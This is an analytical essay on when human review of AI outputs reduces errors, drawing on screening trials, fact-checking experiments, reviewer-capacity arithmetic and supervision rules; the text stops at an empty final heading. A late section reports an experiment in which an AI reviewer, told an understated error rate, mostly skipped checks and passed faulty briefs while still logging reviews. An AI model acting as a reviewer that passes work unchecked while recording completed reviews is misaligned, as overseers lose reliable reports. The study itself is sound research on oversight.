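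Studies in real clinics avoid some of these problems but have others. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot called PreA prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared the notes that specialists wrote with and without its help, and could not tell them apart better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show that they caught its errors, because nobody had recorded which assessments were wrong.

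A catch rate from a trial is therefore a poor guide to what a particular firm or hospital catches. To measure its own rate, a firm or hospital would have to test its own reviewers on its own cases, for instance by planting errors in them. Almost all of these experiments also lasted a few hours at most. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether people who have used the assistant for months still open the documents it cites.

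## Does review still help when the machine is more accurate than the professional?

A professional who corrects some of the machine's mistakes may also change answers that were right, so a high catch rate doesn't by itself make review worthwhile. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of those but also makes 30 of the 960 correct answers wrong. That leaves 50 wrong answers, ten more than without review.

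### When review reduces errors

If all mistakes do equal harm, review helps only when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *s* the share of correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review then helps when

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*), which is the same as *c* / *s* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

In the example *e* is 4%, so review helps only if the catch rate is more than 24 times the spoiling rate. The reviewer catches 50% of errors and spoils about 3.1% of correct answers, a ratio of only about 16.

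The required ratio rises steeply as the machine improves. The table shows this for one reviewer working with three versions of the same software. With each version, the reviewer catches half the errors and makes 2% of the correct answers wrong.

| Machine's errors per 1,000 cases | Corrected | Introduced | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 40 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

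This reviewer helps with the first version and does harm with the third, despite reading just as carefully. In practice, reviewers adapt. They may learn to leave a good machine's answers alone, but then they will probably catch fewer of its mistakes too.

A professional who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its results, as long as her overrides are right more often than they are wrong. A doctor who would get 100 cases wrong unaided can improve on a machine that gets 40 wrong if she overrules it only when she has found something definite, such as an allergy in the patient's record. In the opening example, only 20 of the 50 overrides were right.

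Mistakes rarely do equal harm, so the comparison should weight errors by the harm they do. If the 20 errors that the reviewer corrected were on average twice as harmful as the 30 they introduced, the review prevented 40 units of harm and caused 30, so it was worth doing even though it increased the number of errors.

### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI outperformed the people. Combinations also looked more promising for creating content than for making decisions.

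Those experiments predate today's models, so the average is weak evidence about current software. The pattern is more likely to still apply. Adding a person tended to lower performance on tasks where AI outperformed people, and the number of these tasks grows as AI improves.

Combining two opinions is also difficult in theory. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated parties' probability estimates into yes-or-no decisions will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party, unless it practically always follows the same one. A party is calibrated if 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out to be positive, and likewise for other ratings. The other party can safely step in only on "obvious" cases, and being very confident is not enough to make a case obvious. This is a worst-case result, and someone who knows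 how the two parties' errors are related can often do better. Still, the result gives more support to a doctor who overrules the machine because of a recorded allergy than to one who does so on a strong hunch.

There is also good evidence that people can improve on the machine's accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI systems together were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. But the researchers pooled separate answers, so a clinic would get this benefit only if its doctors diagnosed each patient themselves instead of reviewing the AI's draft.

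### Dividing cases by the machine's confidence

A cheaper option is to use people only where they improve the result. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They earned more for accurate answers.

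Overall, participants got 73.5% right, and GPT-4o alone would have got 73.3%. When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while following GPT-4o would have been no better than chance. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to simply accept it. They also put in less effort when GPT-4o was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

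The lost effort did little damage. Participants' overconfidence in their own findings did more. The researchers estimate that correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. In an earlier study that Agarwal and Moehring worked on, by contrast, professional radiologists judged their own ability about right but gave the AI too little weight. Either bias leads people to overrule an accurate machine too often.

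A second experiment compared five arrangements. The table adds the result for GPT-4o deciding everything.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
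| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's estimate for every statement did slightly worse than the AI alone. Dividing the cases did better than either. By the formula, a reviewer needs a very high ratio of errors corrected to right answers spoiled to improve on the machine where it is confident, because it makes few errors there, while a modest ratio is enough where it is uncertain. Showing people the estimate on the uncertain cases made no measurable difference, so a firm could hide the machine's answer on those cases, which would also stop it from swaying the reviewer.

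In August 2026 the researchers recalculated the results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 86.4% of statements right with web access. They predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people reviewed every statement. If people reviewed only the 13.9% of statements where they have an advantage over the model, accuracy would rise to 86.7%, a gain of 0.3 percentage points that hardly justifies the extra work. Both predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. Some of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key, including 12 of the 20 the researchers checked by hand.

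The participants were lay people with a search engine. A tax specialist knows things that a member of the public can't look up in 45 seconds, so the percentages won't carry over to professional work. Breast screening provides evidence from trained specialists and real patients.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

European screening programmes generally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and most of the images are normal. A programme can fail a woman by recalling her for further tests when she has no cancer, or by missing a cancer that a doctor then diagnoses before her next screening (an interval cancer).

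The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists.

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gave the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer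 were correctly cleared.

A press summary carried by ecancer described the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly did. The result is much stronger evidence that a programme can drop the second reader for low-risk images than that doing so prevents interval cancers. Because the AI both decided how many readings each image got and marked the images, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

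#### The German PRAIM study

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where 119 radiologists used software from the Berlin company Vara when they wished. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" because they looked clearly unsuspicious. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software gave no assessment of the examinations in between.

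With the safety net, the machine checks the radiologist, rather than the usual reverse. The radiologist also commits to an answer before seeing the machine's, which limits automation bias. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the programme would otherwise have missed. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also for cases of cancer.

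| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| How women entered the AI group | At random | Radiologist chose, examination by examination |
| Cancers found with AI | 29% more | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 without (17.6% more) |
| False positives | No difference (98.5% specificity in both groups) | 37.4 recalls per 1,000, against 38.3; a larger share had cancer |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 | Follow-up not yet reported |
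| Reading work | 44% less | Not compared directly; "normal" images took 43% less time than the rest |

The German comparison is weaker because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used Vara's viewer to read the images tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the harder cases, so women with cancer were more likely to end up in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and several checks supported the correction, but only random assignment would have removed the doubt. Some of the extra cancers detected were also very early ones confined to the milk ducts, whose detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Some of these would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to needless treatment.

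#### Was it worth reading the "normal" images?

PRAIM also allows a direct test of human review, because radiologists in the AI group read all 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged normal. They recalled 1,905 women from this set, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 94 needless recalls for every cancer found, compared with about six across the whole AI group.

If every error counts equally, this review does far more harm than good, because it corrects 20 errors and introduces 1,885. But the errors are not equally serious. A needless recall causes anxiety, more scans and sometimes a biopsy, while a missed cancer can be fatal, although another screening or a symptom may still reveal it in time. Reviewing the normal images reduces harm only if missing one of these cancers is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall, and many women might well think it is.

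At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would need about 3,400 hours to read all these images, or 170 hours for each cancer found. A programme short of radiologists could spend those hours on the images that the software did not classify.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the images the AI tagged normal. The AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the comparison group, 15.0% fewer recalls and 56.7% less reading. The calculation used existing readings, so it can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the harder images.

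The tag may have made the radiologists less alert. In the comparison group, where they couldn't see the tag while reading, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that 20 understates how many cancers radiologists would find without seeing the tag.

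### Diagnosis without a human reader

Some regulators now allow software to clear patients by itself. In September 2026, Vara announced that it had the first certified product for reporting a screening mammogram as normal "with no radiologist reading it". The certificate, a CE mark, lets a company sell a device in the European Union. Under its terms, at least one radiologist still reads every examination that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara also monitors performance at each site and watches for changes in the X-ray equipment.

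According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, Vara says around 97% of screening images are normal. AI that clears those images alone could therefore save radiologists a lot of reading. But a CE mark doesn't change the rules of a national programme. When PRAIM ran, Germany's binding guideline required two radiologists to read each woman's images.

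Autonomous reporting began earlier for chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* covered the original approval of ChestLink, which issues reports on normal X-rays without a radiologist. It is still on sale with a CE mark, and Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends it for departments that already use a semi-autonomous version. The software may save only a modest amount of work. In a Danish test reported by AuntMinnie, it cleared only 120 of the 429 X-rays that specialists had judged normal, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. A cautious setting makes errors less likely but leaves most of the work to people.

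The British company Skin Analytics sells DERM, which checks magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions for cancer. It is CE-marked as a Class III device, the highest-risk category. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, a patient whose lesion DERM labels benign can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing the image. A dermatologist reviews anything it labels as cancer or pre-cancer. NHS England suggests that hospitals start with a second reading by a professional and move to autonomous use once they have confidence in the local arrangements.

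NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technology for the NHS, has recommended that the NHS use DERM for three years, on condition that the company collects more evidence. It found that DERM may detect cancer about as accurately as dermatologists, but could not tell whether the system would free up their time.

Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* gives the company's own figure of 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer. If that means that 998 of every 1,000 cleared lesions are harmless, the other two are cancers. NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of cases, and it had over 650,000 urgent referrals in 2023/24. If DERM assessed all of them, it would send home about 195,000 people a year, around 390 of them with cancer. That number should be compared with the number that dermatologists would send home by mistake,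 plus the harm done while patients wait. In the same year, 120,000 people had no answer within the 28-day target.

The United States has been more cautious about X-rays. In June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave breakthrough designation to Aidoc software that would draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). A Harrison.ai product received the same designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's assessment but doesn't permit sale. Both products draft reports rather than clear patients unaided.

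### Three uses of a professional's time

Suppose the machine in the earlier example, which gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong, marks 200 cases as uncertain, and these include 32 of its errors. The same reviewer corrects 18 of the 32 errors but changes six correct answers to wrong ones. In the other 800 cases, the reviewer corrects two of the eight errors but changes 24 correct answers to wrong ones.

| Design | Cases reviewed before release | Wrong results per 1,000 | Main weakness |
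|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviews every case | 1,000 | 50 | Spoils correct answers and takes the most time |
| Professional reviews only uncertain cases | 200 | 28 | Misses errors made with confidence |
| Professional audits the system | None | 40 at first, fewer once someone repairs the faults | The first people affected get no protection |

Reviewing only the uncertain cases works best here because the machine's confidence is a good guide to where its errors are. But the models tested on Indian law were sometimes confidently wrong about recent changes to statutes, and a rule that escalated only uncertain cases would have missed those errors. An organisation has to check the machine's confidence against known answers in its own kind of case before relying on this design.

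Auditing suits software whose mistakes recur and can be undone, such as miscalculating an interest rate. Full review makes most sense while nobody knows the machine's error rate, or when the professional reliably catches a serious kind of error and introduces few new ones. A hospital, for example, can combine the designs by reviewing everything at first, as NHS England suggests for DERM, then reviewing only uncertain cases and auditing a sample of the rest. There may also be reasons other than accuracy for a person to decide, such as a parent's claim to be heard before losing a child.

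### What an average can hide

The case for less review relies on average error rates, which don't reflect how serious each error is. A machine that makes fewer errors than a professional can still do more harm. If one of the machine's 40 errors would kill a patient and the other 39 would each lead to an unnecessary appointment, a reviewer who catches the fatal error is worth having, even if they add 30 unnecessary appointments. This argument works only if the reviewer catches the grave errors and doesn't introduce any. Organisations therefore need to record the number and severity of both the machine's errors and the reviewer's.

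A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If a machine errs in 1% of ordinary cases but in 20% of cases from a group that makes up 2% of patients, its overall error rate is still below 1.4%. Most of the evidence on DERM comes from people with white skin. The limited results for black and brown skin look similar, but NICE and NHS England still require or recommend a professional's review for those patients. This is a sensible use of review because it focuses on patients for whom there is little evidence of the machine's accuracy. It will protect them only if dermatologists are accurate on darker skin, which also needs measuring.

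Finally, a good record may stop applying when the patients or the equipment change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold for calling an image suspicious because the new images differed from the old ones. The change is larger for DERM, because a version released in June 2026 works on ordinary smartphones without the magnifying lens that NHS clinics use, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care*. DERM's accuracy in NHS clinics is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on photographs taken without that lens.

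Reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to detect such changes. A company petitioning the FDA for lighter regulation argued that radiologists would readily notice if an update made their software less safe. The FDA rejected this argument in April 2026 because a doctor often can't know whether the software was right about a patient until after the harm is done, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. With a suspicious mammogram, it may take a biopsy to find out.

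Interval cancers would eventually expose a fault, but Gommers and colleagues published their results three years after the last woman joined MASAI. A screening programme needs an earlier warning, such as a change in the share of images that the software clears. If that share jumps from 57% to 70% in the week after a clinic installs a new scanner, the clinic should put radiologists back on the cleared images until someone finds out why.

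## How many cases can one professional supervise?

Professionals can supervise only as many cases as they have time to review properly. If an office handles *N* cases a day and a proper review takes *t* minutes, its reviewers together need at least *N* × *t* minutes a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the same condition for any institution whose staff must answer for what they approve, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. The multiplication is safe enough, but it is harder to establish how long a proper review takes and how much worse a hurried one is.

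### Working through the capacity condition

Suppose a benefits office handles 2,000 machine-prepared cases a day and a proper review takes 8 minutes. Reviewing every case would take about 267 hours a day. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on reviews, the office needs 45 reviewers. Ten reviewers could spend only 1.8 minutes on each case.

The ten reviewers could still spend 8 minutes on each case, but they would get through only 450 of the day's 2,000 cases. If the other 1,550 had to wait, the backlog would pass 30,000 within 20 working days. The office will probably be tempted to hurry the reviews instead, so that every case is still signed. If 2% of the cases are wrong, that is 40 a day. Reviewers who catch 80% of them miss 8, while reviewers who catch 40% miss 24. Over 250 working days, the lower rate would leave 4,000 more people with a wrong decision.

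Review time also limits how much work the software can save. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in which an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to grade an answer. If reviewing a draft takes as long as grading one, an expert who reviews everything can handle at most 3.7 times as many tasks, even if the drafts are instant and perfect. For g-AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients, review took about 60% as long as a consultation, so by the same calculation a clinician could handle fewer than twice as many patients.

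Hiring can solve a shortage of reviewers if the caseload is stable. It works less well where anyone can submit a case and AI makes submitting easy. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortage by only 2.6 years. A hospital with a fixed number of patients doesn't face this problem, and a law firm can turn clients away, but a court or benefits office usually can't.

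Better tools can shorten a proper review. In the Los Angeles default-judgment experiment, Worledge and colleagues found time savings of 24% to 34% on individual legal requirements, with no sign that students missed more defects. The saving was not statistically significant for the chain of title, one of the hardest points to check. If a similar tool cut review at the benefits office from 8 minutes to 6, the office would need 34 reviewers instead of 45.

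Reviewers can also save time by looking only where errors are likely. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on American food benefits. When ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time, choosing what to review by risk alone cost a median of 2.8 times as much as using both risk and AI flags. But a false flag takes as long to check as a true one, so the cost of relying on flags alone doubles if each flag takes ten minutes to check instead of five.

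An AI system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 2,000 cases a day and 8 minutes per review, the first system would need over four more reviewers than the second.

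### Less time for each case

Some of the best evidence on hurried review comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at one of the junior grades and 23.4 at the senior grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions.

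As examiners' time roughly halved, their grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, after adjusting for years of experience. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take an especially long time to justify. The additional patents also seemed worse, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

The study compares each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, and supervisors assign applications within a technical field largely at random. This is much better than simply comparing busy and idle examiners, though it isn't a randomised experiment. The most senior promotions also reduce the checks on an examiner's own work, which could itself raise the grant rate, but earlier promotions cut the time without changing those checks, which helps to separate the two effects.

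A lack of time pushes patent examiners toward granting patents, because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give a reason for refusing it. A professional reviewing a machine's draft is in a similar position, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong normally approves it. In both jobs, a reviewer who runs out of time will tend to let errors through.

Researchers have studied whether surgical patients' outcomes vary with the number of operations one anaesthesiologist covers. In the United States, an anaesthesiologist, who is a doctor, may give an anaesthetic personally or oversee several nurses and trainees in different operating rooms. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) analysed 578,815 patients at 23 hospitals. The outcome measured was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

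| Overlapping operations per anaesthesiologist | Deaths or major complications, adjusted for risk |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

The gap between the first and last rows is about seven patients in every thousand. This is a correlation, so the workload may not have caused it. The researchers matched patients by health, operation and hospital but could not match them on everything, and a day when one doctor covers four rooms may be a bad day in other ways. If the workload did cause the gap, the harm would be serious, given how many people have surgery. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that other studies need to replicate the result.

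Faster review may cause fewer missed errors than the benefits example assumes. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading speed raises the risk of omissions by 25%. If missed errors in the benefits office also rose by 25% with each doubling of speed, cutting review time from 8 minutes to 1.8 would raise them from 8 to about 13 a day, rather than 24. An office cannot rely on either figure with much confidence.

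### Errors that rarely appear

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers detected about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% of the images did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether professionals at work miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one laboratory session, knowing that it was a study,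 and missed only 12% on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

The clinical comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the laboratory experiment, because its two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. Still, the radiologists should have been at least as motivated when they thought the patients were real. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect of rarity, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. A supervisor may therefore keep noticing missing signatures even when they are rare, but overlook subtle legal errors once those become rare.

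This makes better software less helpful than it appears. If the benefits office's machine improved so that 0.5% of cases were wrong instead of 2%, it would make 10 errors a day instead of 40. Reviewers would miss two of them if they still caught 80%, but four if the rarity of errors lowered their catch rate to 60%. Claimants would still be better off than when reviewers missed eight, but the reviewers would contribute less, and a manager who assumed the old catch rate would expect only half as many missed errors as there were.

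Restoring people's attention is hard. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they were right improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding extra known targets was no better at revealing cancers than having two people screen the images.

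### Effort and better software

Reviewers may also try less hard when they expect the machine to be right. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability from their CVs. He randomly gave them software that was about 85% accurate, software that was about 75% accurate, a nearly perfect predictor, or no software. Those with software knew roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters without software spent about 20 seconds on each CV. Those with the 75%-accurate software spent about 10 seconds more, and those with the 85%-accurate software spent about the same time as those with none.

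In this experiment, recruiters with weaker software put in the extra effort, though people often cite it as proof that good AI makes professionals lazy. The effect on accuracy is uncertain. Recruiters with the weaker software did better on a scale that took account of their confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. When Dell'Acqua counted right and wrong decisions, he found no significant difference between the two groups.

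Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the two groups also read different descriptions of their software. One group read that its software had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its software had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have affected the recruiters' effort. Collins also calculates that recruiters with the better software were right about 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply accepted its advice. An employer who wanted good hires would have gained nothing by giving its recruiters worse software.

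More activity doesn't guarantee better supervision either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. So a log of clicks and minutes isn't enough to establish that a reviewer examined the right thing.

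### When is it worth checking a draft?

Reviewers who check good software less may be using their time well, because checking a sound draft leaves less time for a bad one. Lijo works out how much checking is worthwhile, using a model that naval analysts developed for searching the sea.

In the model, a draft contains at most one important error, and a reviewer who keeps looking has the same chance of finding it in each further minute. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes. Fixing an error before release takes 10 minutes, while dealing with one the reviewer misses takes 600 minutes of somebody's time.

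If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking has roughly a *q*/5 chance of finding one, and finding it saves 590 minutes. That minute therefore saves more time than it takes, on average, if *q* × 590 / 5 is greater than 1, or *q* is above about 0.85%. As the reviewer reads on without finding an error, the draft becomes less likely to contain one. The reviewer should stop when that chance falls to the break-even point.

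The table applies the model to software of different quality.

| Drafts with an error | Minutes worth spending on each | Catch rate | Drafts still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column barely changes. As the software's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a sensible reviewer works faster, and clients receive about as many wrong results as before. Better software reduces that number only once it is good enough to go unchecked. Making errors quicker to find, for example by linking every figure to its source, does reduce the number that reviewers miss. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of drafts still wrong after review would halve.

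The model also gives a rough estimate for the benefits office, because a κ of 5 minutes happens to produce a catch rate of 80% at 8 minutes. At 1.8 minutes, the catch rate would be 30%, so the ten hurried reviewers would miss 28 errors a day, slightly more than the 24 assumed earlier.

The number of reviewers the office should have depends heavily on how much harm a missed error does. With 2% of cases wrong and ten hours of harm per missed error, the suggested review time in the table is 4.3 minutes per case, which requires 24 reviewers. If a missed error took 100 hours to put right, the same caseload would need about 16 minutes per case and 89 reviewers.

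Who bears the consequences of an error also matters. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may spend days on an appeal that takes the office only an hour. If the office counted just that hour, checking would be worthwhile under the model only if more than 10% of its cases were wrong. An office acting rationally in its own interest can therefore supervise far too little, which is a good reason for regulators not to leave the amount of review entirely to the organisation that pays for it.

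Overestimating the software's accuracy wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Believing errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about 7 minutes. To be 95% sure that the software is good enough to leave unchecked, a firm would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

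Lijo applies the same accounting to an earlier experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The AI saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

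The model assumes that reviewers never mistake a correct answer for an error and spoil it, and that they don't get tired. Its smooth curve may also overstate how many errors very short checks catch, since a caseworker who spends the first minute opening the file will find none in that minute. The model is more useful for showing what an office needs to measure than for setting how long each check should take.

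### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs containing nine figures from three companies' official filings, some with one deliberately wrong figure, and could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions set a penalty of three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each missed error, so checking all nine was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

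The reviewer's choices mostly matched the arithmetic when it had the true error rate. It checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews when the rate was 2%, and it checked everything in every review when the rate was 10% or higher. It rarely checked just a few figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the AI's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The AI checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the correct rate, it left none. Based on the times given in the instructions, the understated rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to 135 minutes of lost time later. The AI corrected the error whenever it looked up a figure that exposed it, so errors got through because it checked too little.

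Telling the AI to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing. The experiment involved one model with explicit prices in its instructions, and Lijo says it shows nothing directly about people.

When professionals supervise a chain of AI systems in which one drafts and another reviews, the error rate configured in the reviewer matters. If someone sets an optimistic rate, perhaps from the supplier's brochure, the reviewer may pass nearly everything while still producing a record of completed reviews.

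### Medicare's limit of four anaesthetics

A few regulators have set numerical limits on supervision. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays an anaesthesiologist for "medical direction" of up to four anaesthetics at once. The doctor must examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthetic plan and personally take part in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and bringing them round where these apply. They must also monitor the patient frequently, remain available for emergencies, provide care afterwards and make sure that qualified people carry out the rest of the plan. They may not do other work meanwhile, with a few exceptions such as attending to a short emergency nearby.

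The limit of four is a condition of payment. A doctor may oversee five anaesthetics at once, but Medicare then treats the work as "medical supervision" and pays much less for it. The government introduced the conditions in the 1980s to stop paying doctors for anaesthetics in which they had taken little part. It did not base the limit on patient outcomes. The later staffing study suggests that the limit may be too high, because complications rose with workload even among doctors who stayed within it.

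The conditions can be hard to meet even with fewer than four patients. Richard Epstein and Franklin Dexter analysed a year of one hospital's records and reported in 2012 that, if each doctor covered two rooms, on 35% of days at least one patient would have reached a critical stage with no doctor free. With three rooms each, this would have happened nearly every day. Most of the clashes came early in the morning, because many operations start at the same time.

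Doctors can get round the rule by falsely recording that they were present, or by interpreting it loosely. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 2016, a nurse anaesthetist accused a Kansas City practice of billing for medical direction although its doctors were not in the operating room when patients woke from anaesthesia. The practice argued that waking continues in the recovery room, where its doctors did see patients. The court found the rule ambiguous and the practice's interpretation reasonable, and ruled in its favour.

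Medicare normally splits the fee for a directed anaesthetic equally between the doctor and the nurse anaesthetist, but pays a nurse who works without direction the full amount. A practice that misses one of the conditions for direction can lawfully bill the case as the nurse's own, and may therefore lose little. The bill is accurate, but the limit then controls how practices describe their supervision more than how much supervision patients get.

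### The daily limit on cervical slides

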